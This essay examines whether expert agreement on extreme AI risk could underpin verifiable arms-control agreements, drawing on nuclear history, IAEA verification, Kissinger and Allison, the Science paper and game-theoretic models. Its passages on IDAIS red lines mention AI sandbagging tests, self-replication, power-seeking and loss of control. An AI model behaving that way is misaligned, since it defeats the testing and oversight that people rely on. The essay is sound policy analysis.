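# Whether scientific agreement on extreme AI risks can support arms-control agreements between states

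## What an arms-control agreement needs, and where expert opinion comes in

In arms control, states agree to limit the development, testing, possession or use of weapons, with or without a treaty. The best-known agreements date from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the past few years, some scientists and former statesmen have proposed extending arms control to artificial intelligence. They reason that if experts agree AI could cause a catastrophe, rival governments can come to accept limits on it that each side can verify, as happened with nuclear weapons. The best-known statements of the idea are a 2023 essay by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison, and a 2024 paper in the journal *Science* by a group led by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

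Extreme risk usually means the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because AI systems act on their own. Whether scientific agreement about that risk could support an arms-control deal between rival states depends on what such deals need to last.

### What arms control covers

The most widely used definition of arms control, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), comes from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They started from the idea that even enemies usually share some interests. Both sides may want to avoid a war that neither chose, to spend less on preparing for war, and to suffer less if it comes.

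The agreements themselves take several forms:

- **Bans.** In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, Washington and Moscow gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
- **Ceilings.** New START, a US-Russian treaty due to run out in February 2026, held each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them.
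- **Test limits.** The parties to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left only underground ones.
- **Notification.** In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least a day's warning before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

Notification is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what anyone can build. The classic example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Such measures are easier to agree on because they cost little and don't change the military balance. For the same reason, agreement on a hotline is not evidence that the two states would accept limits on their weapons.

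Non-proliferation aims to limit the number of states that have a weapon, rather than the size of each state's arsenal as a ceiling does. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states kept the bomb, and most of the world's countries renounced it in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament.

### Four needs

Scholars have no settled recipe for success. Daase and Kuhn stress the state of relations between the powers, domestic politics and individual leaders: without both Reagan and Gorbachev, they suggest, there might have been no INF Treaty. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, ask instead whether states want a limit and whether they could make it work. Between them the two accounts point to four things that a durable agreement needs:

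1. a shared interest in restraint;
2. an object that the parties can define;
3. a way to check compliance;
4. a response to cheating.

Horror at a weapon is not enough to give states a shared interest in restraint. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, yet states have outlawed chemical weapons almost everywhere and kept their nuclear arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to military value, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Trager (2022) states more bluntly in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful."

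The United States and the Soviet Union limited the weapons they valued most but declined to abolish them. Schelling had described their predicament in 1958 with the story of a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation. Two rivals in that position can want the same limit even if they share no other goal. The basis for an agreement would be a particular outcome that both governments fear more than they want the advantage of going ahead.

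States willing to make an agreement must still specify exactly what they are giving up, and loose wording has caused agreements to fail before. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas only if it was released from projectiles. When Germany first used chlorine on a large scale, at Ypres, its troops released the gas from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. Complete bans tend to hold up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. The long and complex US-Soviet treaties are an exception. Lamberth and Scharre attribute their success to easier conditions, since only two parties had to agree and the treaties limited what each side built in peacetime, not how it fought.

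Negotiators also often limit a stand-in for the thing that worries them. Several Cold War treaties covered whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because it is much easier to recognise a missile's type than to tell what is inside it. An agreement on AI badly needs such a stand-in because nobody agrees on what counts as AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare a rule of "no AI" to nineteenth-century states declaring "no industrialization".

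A few agreements have had no formal means of verification. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention decided that they could not monitor every laboratory capable of making a weapon, and the Soviet Union later violated the convention on a large scale. Trager thinks the convention has still been worthwhile because it made work on biological weapons something no scientist could admit to. This is a real benefit, but it does little to reassure a government whose rival is running a secret programme.

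Finally, an agreement needs a way to deal with violations. Daase and Kuhn describe arms control as a game in which each party still has a reason to cheat after signing, and no world police exists to enforce the rules. In practice, the usual sanction is reciprocity, meaning that if one party breaks a rule, the others will too. Before ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that it would cease to bind them if another country failed to comply. James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, cited by Lamberth and Scharre, found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Fear of retaliation in kind matters more to whether an agreement lasts than its legal status, which Lamberth and Scharre find makes little difference. Many advocates of arms control nevertheless favour ratified treaties because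 these spell out obligations and sanctions.

Reciprocity can punish an accident, however. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities, until German aircraft strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Reciprocity also works only if the injured party can still respond. If breaking an agreement gave one side a lead that the other could never close, the threat to do likewise would do little to deter it.

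### How checking works

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It can make secret violations slow, expensive and likely to be discovered, which reduces the risk honest parties take by complying, though it never provides certainty.

The least intrusive verification methods work from a distance. Satellites photograph missile silos and factories, seismic stations detect underground explosions, and air samplers catch radioactive particles. Diplomats call the equipment a state runs for itself "national technical means". The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to verify the first ceilings on their strategic weapons, agreed in 1972. With declarations, each party also lists its weapons and facilities, and the other compares the list with what it sees. On-site inspection is the most intrusive method. Inspectors may come to establish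 a baseline, return on a regular schedule, or arrive at short notice because something looks wrong.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals themselves. Civilian nuclear technology has a standing inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. Its technical measures, called safeguards, follow a yearly cycle, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. The agency gathers what information it can about a country and compares it with the country's own declarations. It then chooses measures suited to that country, carries them out, follows up any inconsistencies and publishes a conclusion.

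Much of the work of nuclear safeguards resembles auditing. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) lists nuclear material accounting, physical measurements, surveillance, environmental sampling and tamper-evident seals among the measures. Under the wider rights of access that many states have granted, the IAEA must usually give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, or as little as two hours if it accompanies an inspection at the same site. According to the agency's own figures, reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals.

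Even this system has trouble showing that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the states that had given it the wider access. For another 61, it could vouch only for the material they had declared, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. In the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, the agency checks only selected civilian facilities, under voluntary arrangements. People who propose "an IAEA for AI" are therefore borrowing a model that mostly checks states without nuclear weapons and has never policed a limit on the great powers' arsenals.

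The agency also needs a country's consent to inspect. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that Iran had refused inspectors access to its bombed facilities since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Iran had not said what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the agency's Board of Governors can report a country for breaking its obligations, but the agency cannot force a country to let inspectors in. Remote methods do not fully replace inspections. Since North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings. Georgia Tech notes that once somebody breaks the seals and removes the cameras, inspectors lose their continuous record of what is where.

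States can have a legitimate reason to resist inspection, because an inspection good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard this transparency-security trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control in general. Daase and Kuhn add that governments admit intrusive inspectors when they already trust each other somewhat, so the strictest checks are hardest to get where they are most needed.

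### What there would be to limit

Proposals for limits on AI mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A developer produces such a system in a training run, the computation that turns a large body of data into a working model. Specialised chips supply the processing power, known as compute. Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days of continuous use.

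These units matter to arms control because software is hard to inspect. A weapon with a sophisticated program may look like one without it, and a state could change the program after the inspectors leave. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them, so compute is the obvious candidate for a stand-in, much as missile range was.

A limit on training compute is imperfect. Using a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so the limit does little about a model that somebody has already copied or stolen. The compute needed for a given result also keeps falling. Lamberth and Scharre report that it halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021 for one standard test of image recognition. Over nine years, that is twelve halvings, or a reduction of about four-thousandfold. A limit written in FLOP would need regular revision, and the parties would have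 to agree each time.

### What experts can contribute

Experts' most public role is to warn of danger, and this is what people usually mean by "scientific agreement". But even a unanimous warning can leave a government unsure what to do. When Trager wrote in 2022, AI researchers agreed that systems whose aims diverge from human values are dangerous, but disagreed about how dangerous. The degree of danger is what matters most to a government weighing a military or economic lead against a possible catastrophe.

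Experts can also help define what states should limit. A general statement of concern is of little use for this, because someone has to propose a number of FLOP, or a list of forbidden capabilities with a test for each, and defend that choice against colleagues who would set a different limit. For roughly this reason, Lamberth and Scharre want AI scientists and engineers included in talks between governments, to keep the discussion technically realistic. They also recommend informal channels, including Track II talks, which private experts from rival countries hold with their governments' knowledge but without authority to bind them.

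Experts can also build the tools for verifying compliance. Nuclear verification relies on instruments that people had to invent and both sides had to trust. For AI, Lamberth and Scharre mention software that might confirm how a program behaves without revealing its contents, and devices that would alert inspectors if someone alters the program. Neither was ready when they wrote. Developing these tools takes engineering work that open letters cannot replace.

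A group of experts may agree in one of these roles and be deeply divided in another. Ten thousand researchers could sign the same warning without agreeing on a single threshold. A small team could perfect a monitoring device even if its members disagreed about the danger. A warning might help create a shared interest, technical advice might settle what to limit, and better instruments might make it possible to check compliance. It is harder to see what scientists could add to the fourth need, a response to cheating, because there a government has to decide what it is prepared to risk.

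## What Kissinger and Allison and the Science authors argued

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison thought nobody could yet say how dangerous AI was, but wanted the American and Chinese leaders to talk about it anyway. The scientists led by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote mostly about what governments should do at home. These are the two best-known texts on AI arms control, and neither claims that scientists agree about the danger and that rival states will therefore sign a treaty. Anyone making that full argument has to combine the two texts and add some steps that neither contains.

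### The essay in *Foreign Affairs*

Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) opens with the fears that machines might end humanity's mastery of the world, that small groups might make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers, and that AI might erode the nuclear deterrents that support today's international order. "No one can answer these questions with confidence," they write, but they argue that leaders should start making hard choices now and expect to revise them repeatedly. Two years of discussions with leading technologists persuaded them that the possible catastrophe was too serious to wait for better knowledge. They cite no survey and claim no scientific consensus.

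Kissinger and Allison conclude from nuclear history that deadly enemies can still share particular interests. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb out of other countries' hands, and each wanted the other to guard its weapons against rogue actors. Scientists play only a small part in this history. Kissinger and Allison recall that Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after pressing for radical controls, that eminent scientists issued a warning in a 1955 manifesto, and that Moscow rejected the first American plan for international control. Some limits came fairly early, such as the ban on atmospheric tests to protect people from fallout. But in their account, the superpowers rethought their whole relationship only once neither could attack without being destroyed in return. By 1962, a president had a believable estimate of the danger to his own country. US intelligence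 estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

Kissinger and Allison reject Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for control by a global body. They argue that these proposals repeat ideas from the nuclear era that failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They claim that no great power has ever given up developing a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own nuclear weapons.

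That claim still leaves room for arms control. Kissinger and Allison count as successes the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defences and their later agreements to cut existing arsenals. But they think it is impossible to ask a great power to stay out of a technology altogether. By their reasoning, states might be able to negotiate a ceiling on something both sides possess, while a ban on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet would be very hard to get.

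They also list three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons:

- **Private companies are developing it.** They are far ahead of any government effort, and as they weigh risks against rewards they are certain to give too little weight to national interests.
- **It is digital.** Nuclear weapons were physical objects that a rival could count. Advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly observe its deployment.
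- **It is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations.** Nuclear arms control took decades. Restraints on AI would have to come before states build it into their security systems and before machines set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 thought likely within five years.

Kissinger and Allison proposed that a US national commission of respected former leaders recommend mandatory safeguards, including a requirement that companies test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. They also wanted President Biden and President Xi to talk privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. American and Chinese AI scientists would then form an advisory group, modelled on Track II,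 to inform the next round of talks. Formal negotiations would come later, first among the countries with advanced AI programmes, and should produce an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA.

The last part of this plan fits poorly with the rest, because Kissinger and Allison recommend an international agency after rejecting Marcus's global body for infringing sovereignty. If they had in mind an agency with powers as limited as the IAEA's, it is unclear what it would do about the two countries that worried them most. They also say that AI is advancing too quickly for long negotiations, and leave formal ones for the longer run. Although "arms control" is in the title, they never say what the United States and China should limit, and they offer no threshold, list of forbidden systems or inspection scheme. They propose how the two governments might begin to find out whether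 they have anything to agree on.

### Kissinger's earlier doubts and Allison's later ones

Kissinger had been far more doubtful four years earlier. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2019, the journalist Thomas Friedman asked him whether AI needed regulation, as nuclear weapons had. According to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), he called arms control a "theory of numbers" that depended on transparency. He said transparency would be very hard to establish for AI, where the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons. Wladawsky-Berger (2019), who attended, reports that Kissinger hoped to see concepts comparable to those of arms control within ten years, apparently for AI-based cyberattacks, but said "We don't have that yet."

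He explained the objection more fully that August in *The Metamorphosis*, an article in The Atlantic written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They argued that arms control works by disclosure. If AI invents new weapons and tactics through secret simulation, a state benefits from its rivals' ignorance of them and would lose that advantage by negotiating openly. Control of such weapons therefore "becomes elusive, if not impossible." This is an extreme form of the transparency-security trade-off, because these weapons and tactics depend on surprise, while a missile still works after the enemy has counted it.

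At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger recalled the seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech whose ideas had later shaped nuclear arms control. He said that nothing comparable existed for AI inside the United States, and that the United States and China had not even begun such discussions with each other. He still worried that a government warning its adversary against some use of AI might give the adversary the idea. But he hoped the two countries' leaders would meet, recognise a joint obligation to avoid destroying civilisation, and convince each other that they believed in a continuing dialogue.

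By 2023 Kissinger still had not answered his own objection, and the essay repeats it in the passage about AI being digital and hard to observe. But he now thought leaders should start talking without an answer. The proposed group of American and Chinese scientists looks like an attempt to recreate the old seminars with both countries taking part.

Allison wrote about the subject again in 2024, after Kissinger's death, and sounded less sure than the essay had. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he summarised a week of discussion among former officials and business leaders, and reported that nobody knew how likely the extreme risks were or what to do about them. The essay had called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, but he now called the differences more salient. He also doubted that Washington could control its own companies. Unless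 something went catastrophically wrong, he expected it to have no more success limiting AI over the next decade than it had had with social media. If he is right, an American president would have little to offer China in arms-control talks.

The American national security community, Allison added, was almost unanimous that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and he expected a fierce rivalry with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his line about that rivalry as an example of the belief that a race is inevitable, and argues against that belief. The quotation is accurate, but in the next section of his paper Allison makes the case for exploring arms control with China. His example is the electronic lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Once the United States had such locks, it had an interest in the Soviet Union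 developing them too. Allison thinks the United States can compete for the lead while looking for interests it shares with China, as it did with the Soviet Union in the Cold War. This is a narrower kind of arms control than many scientists want, because a lock makes a rival's weapon safer for everyone without making the rival any weaker.

### The paper in *Science*

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, come closer to speaking for science. Most of the 25 authors are computer scientists, and the others include scholars of law and governance, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue at Tsinghua University, and Qiqi Gao at the East China University of Political Science and Law. A preprint came out in October 2023, the same month as Kissinger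 and Allison's essay, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI safety summit in Seoul.

The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), said that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. This agreement has some value, especially because the group includes prominent Chinese academics. A government will find it harder to dismiss the warning as a rival's propaganda if its own country's scientists signed it. But the agreement is among 25 people who chose to write a paper together, and the four in China signed as individuals, so their signatures don't show what the Chinese government believes.

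In the abstract of their own version of the text, the authors call it a "short consensus paper" but also say that researchers lack a consensus about how exactly the extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The abstract of the published version, as RAND reproduces it in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), leaves out the phrase "consensus paper" and mentions only the disagreement about how to manage the risks. The fuller admission matters more for arms control, because if experts disagree about how a catastrophe would come about, they will have trouble telling negotiators what to limit.

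Bengio and colleagues say we must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains within the current decade or the next. They warn that such systems could pursue goals nobody intended and that humans might irreversibly lose control of them, with consequences up to and including extinction. They attach no probability to any of this, arguing instead that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. That argument may be enough to justify a larger budget for a regulator, but it is less clearly enough to justify a government giving up a lead over its main rival.

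Most of the specific demands in "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" concern companies and national regulators. The paper calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and on developers of frontier AI to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. It also calls for external auditors to have on-site access from the start of a model's development. For exceptionally capable systems, it says governments must be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. A state would need many of these powers to keep any agreement it signed, because a government that can't inspect its own laboratories can't make reliable promises about them to another government. But admitting domestic auditors is much easier than admitting a rival state's.

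*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* calls for international governance in general terms. It comes closest to arms control in one sentence, where it argues that national institutions should be able to "facilitate international agreements and partnerships" to address international race dynamics. It cites two papers on possible international bodies but proposes no treaty of its own. Space may be part of the reason, since the *Science* version is only four pages long. At least one author wanted more. Speaking for herself in the University of Oxford release, Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist in Toronto, said that countries must make agreements that restrict the development and use of AI and enforce information sharing to monitor compliance.

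"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This is meant to make regulation politically possible even among people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. The paper doesn't develop the idea for use between states, but it could be useful there. Two governments that disagree about the timing might still agree now on what they would do if dangerous AI arrived. They would have to agree on how to test for those capabilities, and each would have to trust the other's results.

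### From expert agreement to a treaty

Put together, the two texts suggest an argument with five steps:

1. Experts agree that advanced AI carries an extreme risk, and roughly how large it is.
2. The leaders of both rival states believe them.
3. Because they believe it, each leader would rather see both states hold back than go ahead while the other holds back.
4. The two sides find a limit that each can check.
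5. They write it into an agreement, with a response to cheating.

Bengio and colleagues supply part of the first step, since they agree that the risk is real but not on its size. The summit and advisory group that Kissinger and Allison propose are a way to take the second step, and the nuclear history they describe is a reason to think the third is possible. Neither text contributes much to the fourth. Kissinger and Allison mention that AI is difficult to observe but don't pursue the point, and the *Science* paper leaves audits to national regulators. The fifth step gets a single sentence, which proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA.

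In the third step, a belief about science would have to change what a state wants. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) supports this step with the NPT, whose members strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk and so accepted inspections that might otherwise have looked too expensive or intrusive. But full inspections applied only to the states that renounced the bomb, which weakens the precedent. The paper also assumes that governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, which is what experts would have to bring about for the argument here to work.

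### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what belief can change. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both race and get 1 instead of 3. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain gives little assurance because each side would gain by breaking it.

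Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe in which each state loses 100, whichever state caused it. The probability is 5% if one state races and 5.5% if both do. A 5% chance of losing 100 lowers a state's expected payoff by 5.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff without the danger | Probability of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 5% | 0 |
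| Both race | 1 | 5.5% | -4.5 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 5% | -5 |

If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 from restraint and 0 from racing, so it has no reason to cheat if it trusts the rival. If the rival races, racing is still slightly better than restraint (-4.5 against -5). This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma, in which each state will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will.

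With these numbers, a state should hold back from racing if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance (about 14%) that its rival will do the same. This threshold depends on how dangerous the state's leader thinks racing is. In the next table, the second racer always adds half a percentage point to the risk, and everything else stays as before.

| Believed probability of catastrophe if one state races | Expected payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will restrain |
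|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | No level is enough |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 5% | 0 | 14% |
| 10% | -5 | 6% |

The first row shows that one sceptical leader is enough to prevent an arms-control agreement, which is a problem for anyone who relies on expert consensus. A leader who puts the risk at 1% expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so he will race even against a rival he trusts completely. The other leader may accept the 5% estimate, but if he realises what his counterpart thinks, he will race too, because racing is the better response to a rival who races.

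The dividing line in this example is 2%, so leaders' estimates of the risk matter a great deal. Experts could agree unanimously that AI might cause a catastrophe, and one leader could still put the probability at 1% and the other at 10%. A joint statement without a number, like the one in *Science*, would be compatible with both estimates.

Even a high estimate of the risk may not persuade a state to hold back on its own. If its rival is racing anyway, most of the danger already exists, and joining the race adds only half a percentage point. Restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did only if joining added more than a full percentage point. To persuade a government to stop alone, scientists would have to show how much its own programme adds to the danger, which is harder than showing that AI is dangerous.

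### What fuller models add

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They accept the usual premise for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that the same advantage makes racing dangerous. A technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that lost control of it. A rival might attack to stop the project, and whoever ran the system could overthrow democracy at home. States that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Verification could then be "far from perfect", because states would want to cheat only if they feared that others would.

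One of their own numerical examples suggests more caution. They imagine the United States close to building superintelligence, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which would mean either the same catastrophe or being at China's mercy. The United States considers the two equally bad, so it goes ahead, knowingly accepting the 10% risk. More agreement among scientists about that risk wouldn't change that decision. To hold back, the United States would need to believe that the chance of China building the system was below 10%, which is a lot of assurance to expect from an imperfect inspection.

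The difference comes from how bad it is to be left behind. In the worked example, being left behind does little harm compared with a mutual race. If a state left behind got -20 instead of 0 before counting the catastrophe, it would need to be about 87% confident in its rival, rather than 14%. So leaders who agree completely about the danger of AI can still need very different amounts of checking, depending on how decisive they think a lead would be.

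Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work this out in a more general model of two states deciding whether to pause. Their paper is a preprint, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. They measure the cost of losing control, C, in units of what a safe victory would be worth. A pause is the best reply to a pause when

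C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and the best reply to a racing rival when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. They set s, the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, at 0.85. P is the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy. B, the boost from racing, equals (1 − s) divided by a measure of how uncertain the technology is.

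For two equally matched states, with a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and the low uncertainty of 0.1 that the authors use in one of their cases, B is 1.5. Pausing then becomes the best reply to a rival that pauses once losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It becomes the best reply to a rival that races only when that ratio reaches about 8.9. The two states race if the ratio is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. In the wide range between, where leaders take the danger seriously without thinking it outweighs everything else, the result depends on whether the states trust each other.

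In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is harder to persuade when the states are unequal. A leader with a 90% chance of winning will match a pause at any value of C, while the laggard will do so only once C reaches about 3.7. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects the opposite. He thinks a state that sees a chance of a lasting monopoly has no reason to accept monitoring, which would only help others catch up. The disagreement is mostly about what a pause does. In the model, the leader can pause and still go on to win safely. If an agreement would wipe out the leader's advantage, Daley's worry seems to me more realistic, and both Washington and Beijing would want to know whether the agreement they were signing would do that.

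Roussel and colleagues also take as given that losing control would do both players the same harm, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that governments are coming to see this harm as greater, citing the warnings of 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries set up soon afterwards. This shows that experts can get governments to pay attention. But an institute that tests models costs little, and a state can fund one while racing as hard as before.

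### Belief and checking

Leaders who think AI is more dangerous have more reason to accept inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that can pause or advance, and shows that neither will accept verification that harms it more than it gains from cooperating instead of racing. In the worked example, that gain is 2 if there is no danger (3 minus 1), 3.5 for a leader who believes the 1% estimate, and 7.5 for one who believes the 5% estimate. If inspectors would unavoidably learn secrets worth 5, the leader who believes 5% would let them in and the one who believes 1% would refuse. Some seemingly technical disputes about intrusive inspections may really be about how dangerous AI is.

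Verification, in turn, depends on a shared view of the danger. Katzke and Futerman quote Allan Krass, who wrote that nuclear verification can only serve a process founded on "a mutually shared recognition of the futility and danger of the arms race". Daley agrees that checking can't create a shared interest where none exists. A perfect monitoring system would not persuade the leader who puts the risk at 1% to hold back, because he wants to race even when he is sure his rival won't.

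Expert agreement can support a treaty only if it reaches both leaders and concerns the size of the risk as well as its existence, and only if each leader knows that the other is convinced. The private conversation Kissinger and Allison proposed, in which each president would explain how he personally saw the danger, is a sensible way to do that. But even if both presidents left fully persuaded, they would still be in the assurance game. Each would want to show restraint if the other did, but neither could learn what was happening in the other's data centres from any scientist's estimate of the risk.

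## The case for a binding treaty with inspections

Supporters of a binding treaty want inspectors inside each country's data centres, because they don't expect either president to take the other's word for what is happening there. They go further than Kissinger and Allison or the *Science* paper, mainly because national regulators have no authority abroad. If one reckless developer could cause a global catastrophe, a country can't protect itself by controlling only its own companies.

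### What Chinese and Western scientists asked for together

The mildest version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a Chinese co-author of the *Science* paper, signed the group's 2024 statements from Beijing and Venice.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a meeting in Beijing, warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The participants proposed red lines that no developer should let an AI system cross, including making bioweapons and launching cyberattacks, according to Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, which relays a Financial Times report. They compared the cooperation they wanted with Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear conflict. Transformer's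 *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* describes what appears to be the same statement and lists further prohibitions on autonomous replication, seeking power and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Rival governments could probably accept such lines fairly easily, since neither wants an AI that copies itself beyond anyone's control. Testing whether a system crosses them is harder, partly because a system that sandbags hides its abilities from the tester.

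IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice that September, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those from Beijing. An international body would bring the national authorities together and make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists as model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time, the body could also set standards for verifying that each state was enforcing the rules at home, and states could penalise one another for failures, for instance by closing their markets.

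In this scheme, foreign inspectors would mostly check another country's regulator, which is less intrusive than searching its laboratories. The penalty suits companies that want to sell abroad, but it would do little about a secret military programme with no customers. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that states would eventually need to "go further".

The IDAIS scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside China's World AI Conference. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, their "Shanghai Consensus" again called for red lines, and for research on AI that is safe by design. The same newsletter reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned of losing control of systems that improve themselves. His briefing is a small piece of evidence that Chinese scientists can reach their own leaders, an assumption the IDAIS statements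 rely on. In September 2025, some of the same Chinese scientists joined more than 200 signatories who asked governments to put enforceable red lines into operation by the end of 2026. The signatories didn't specify the lines, and Transformer expected American opposition to keep the appeal from changing much.

### Why some want a ban

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, with precedents and commentary for each article. The draft is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

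Their argument starts from expert opinion. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments tolerate nothing close to that risk from nuclear power or any other industry. Licensing wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human aims. A halt also has to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

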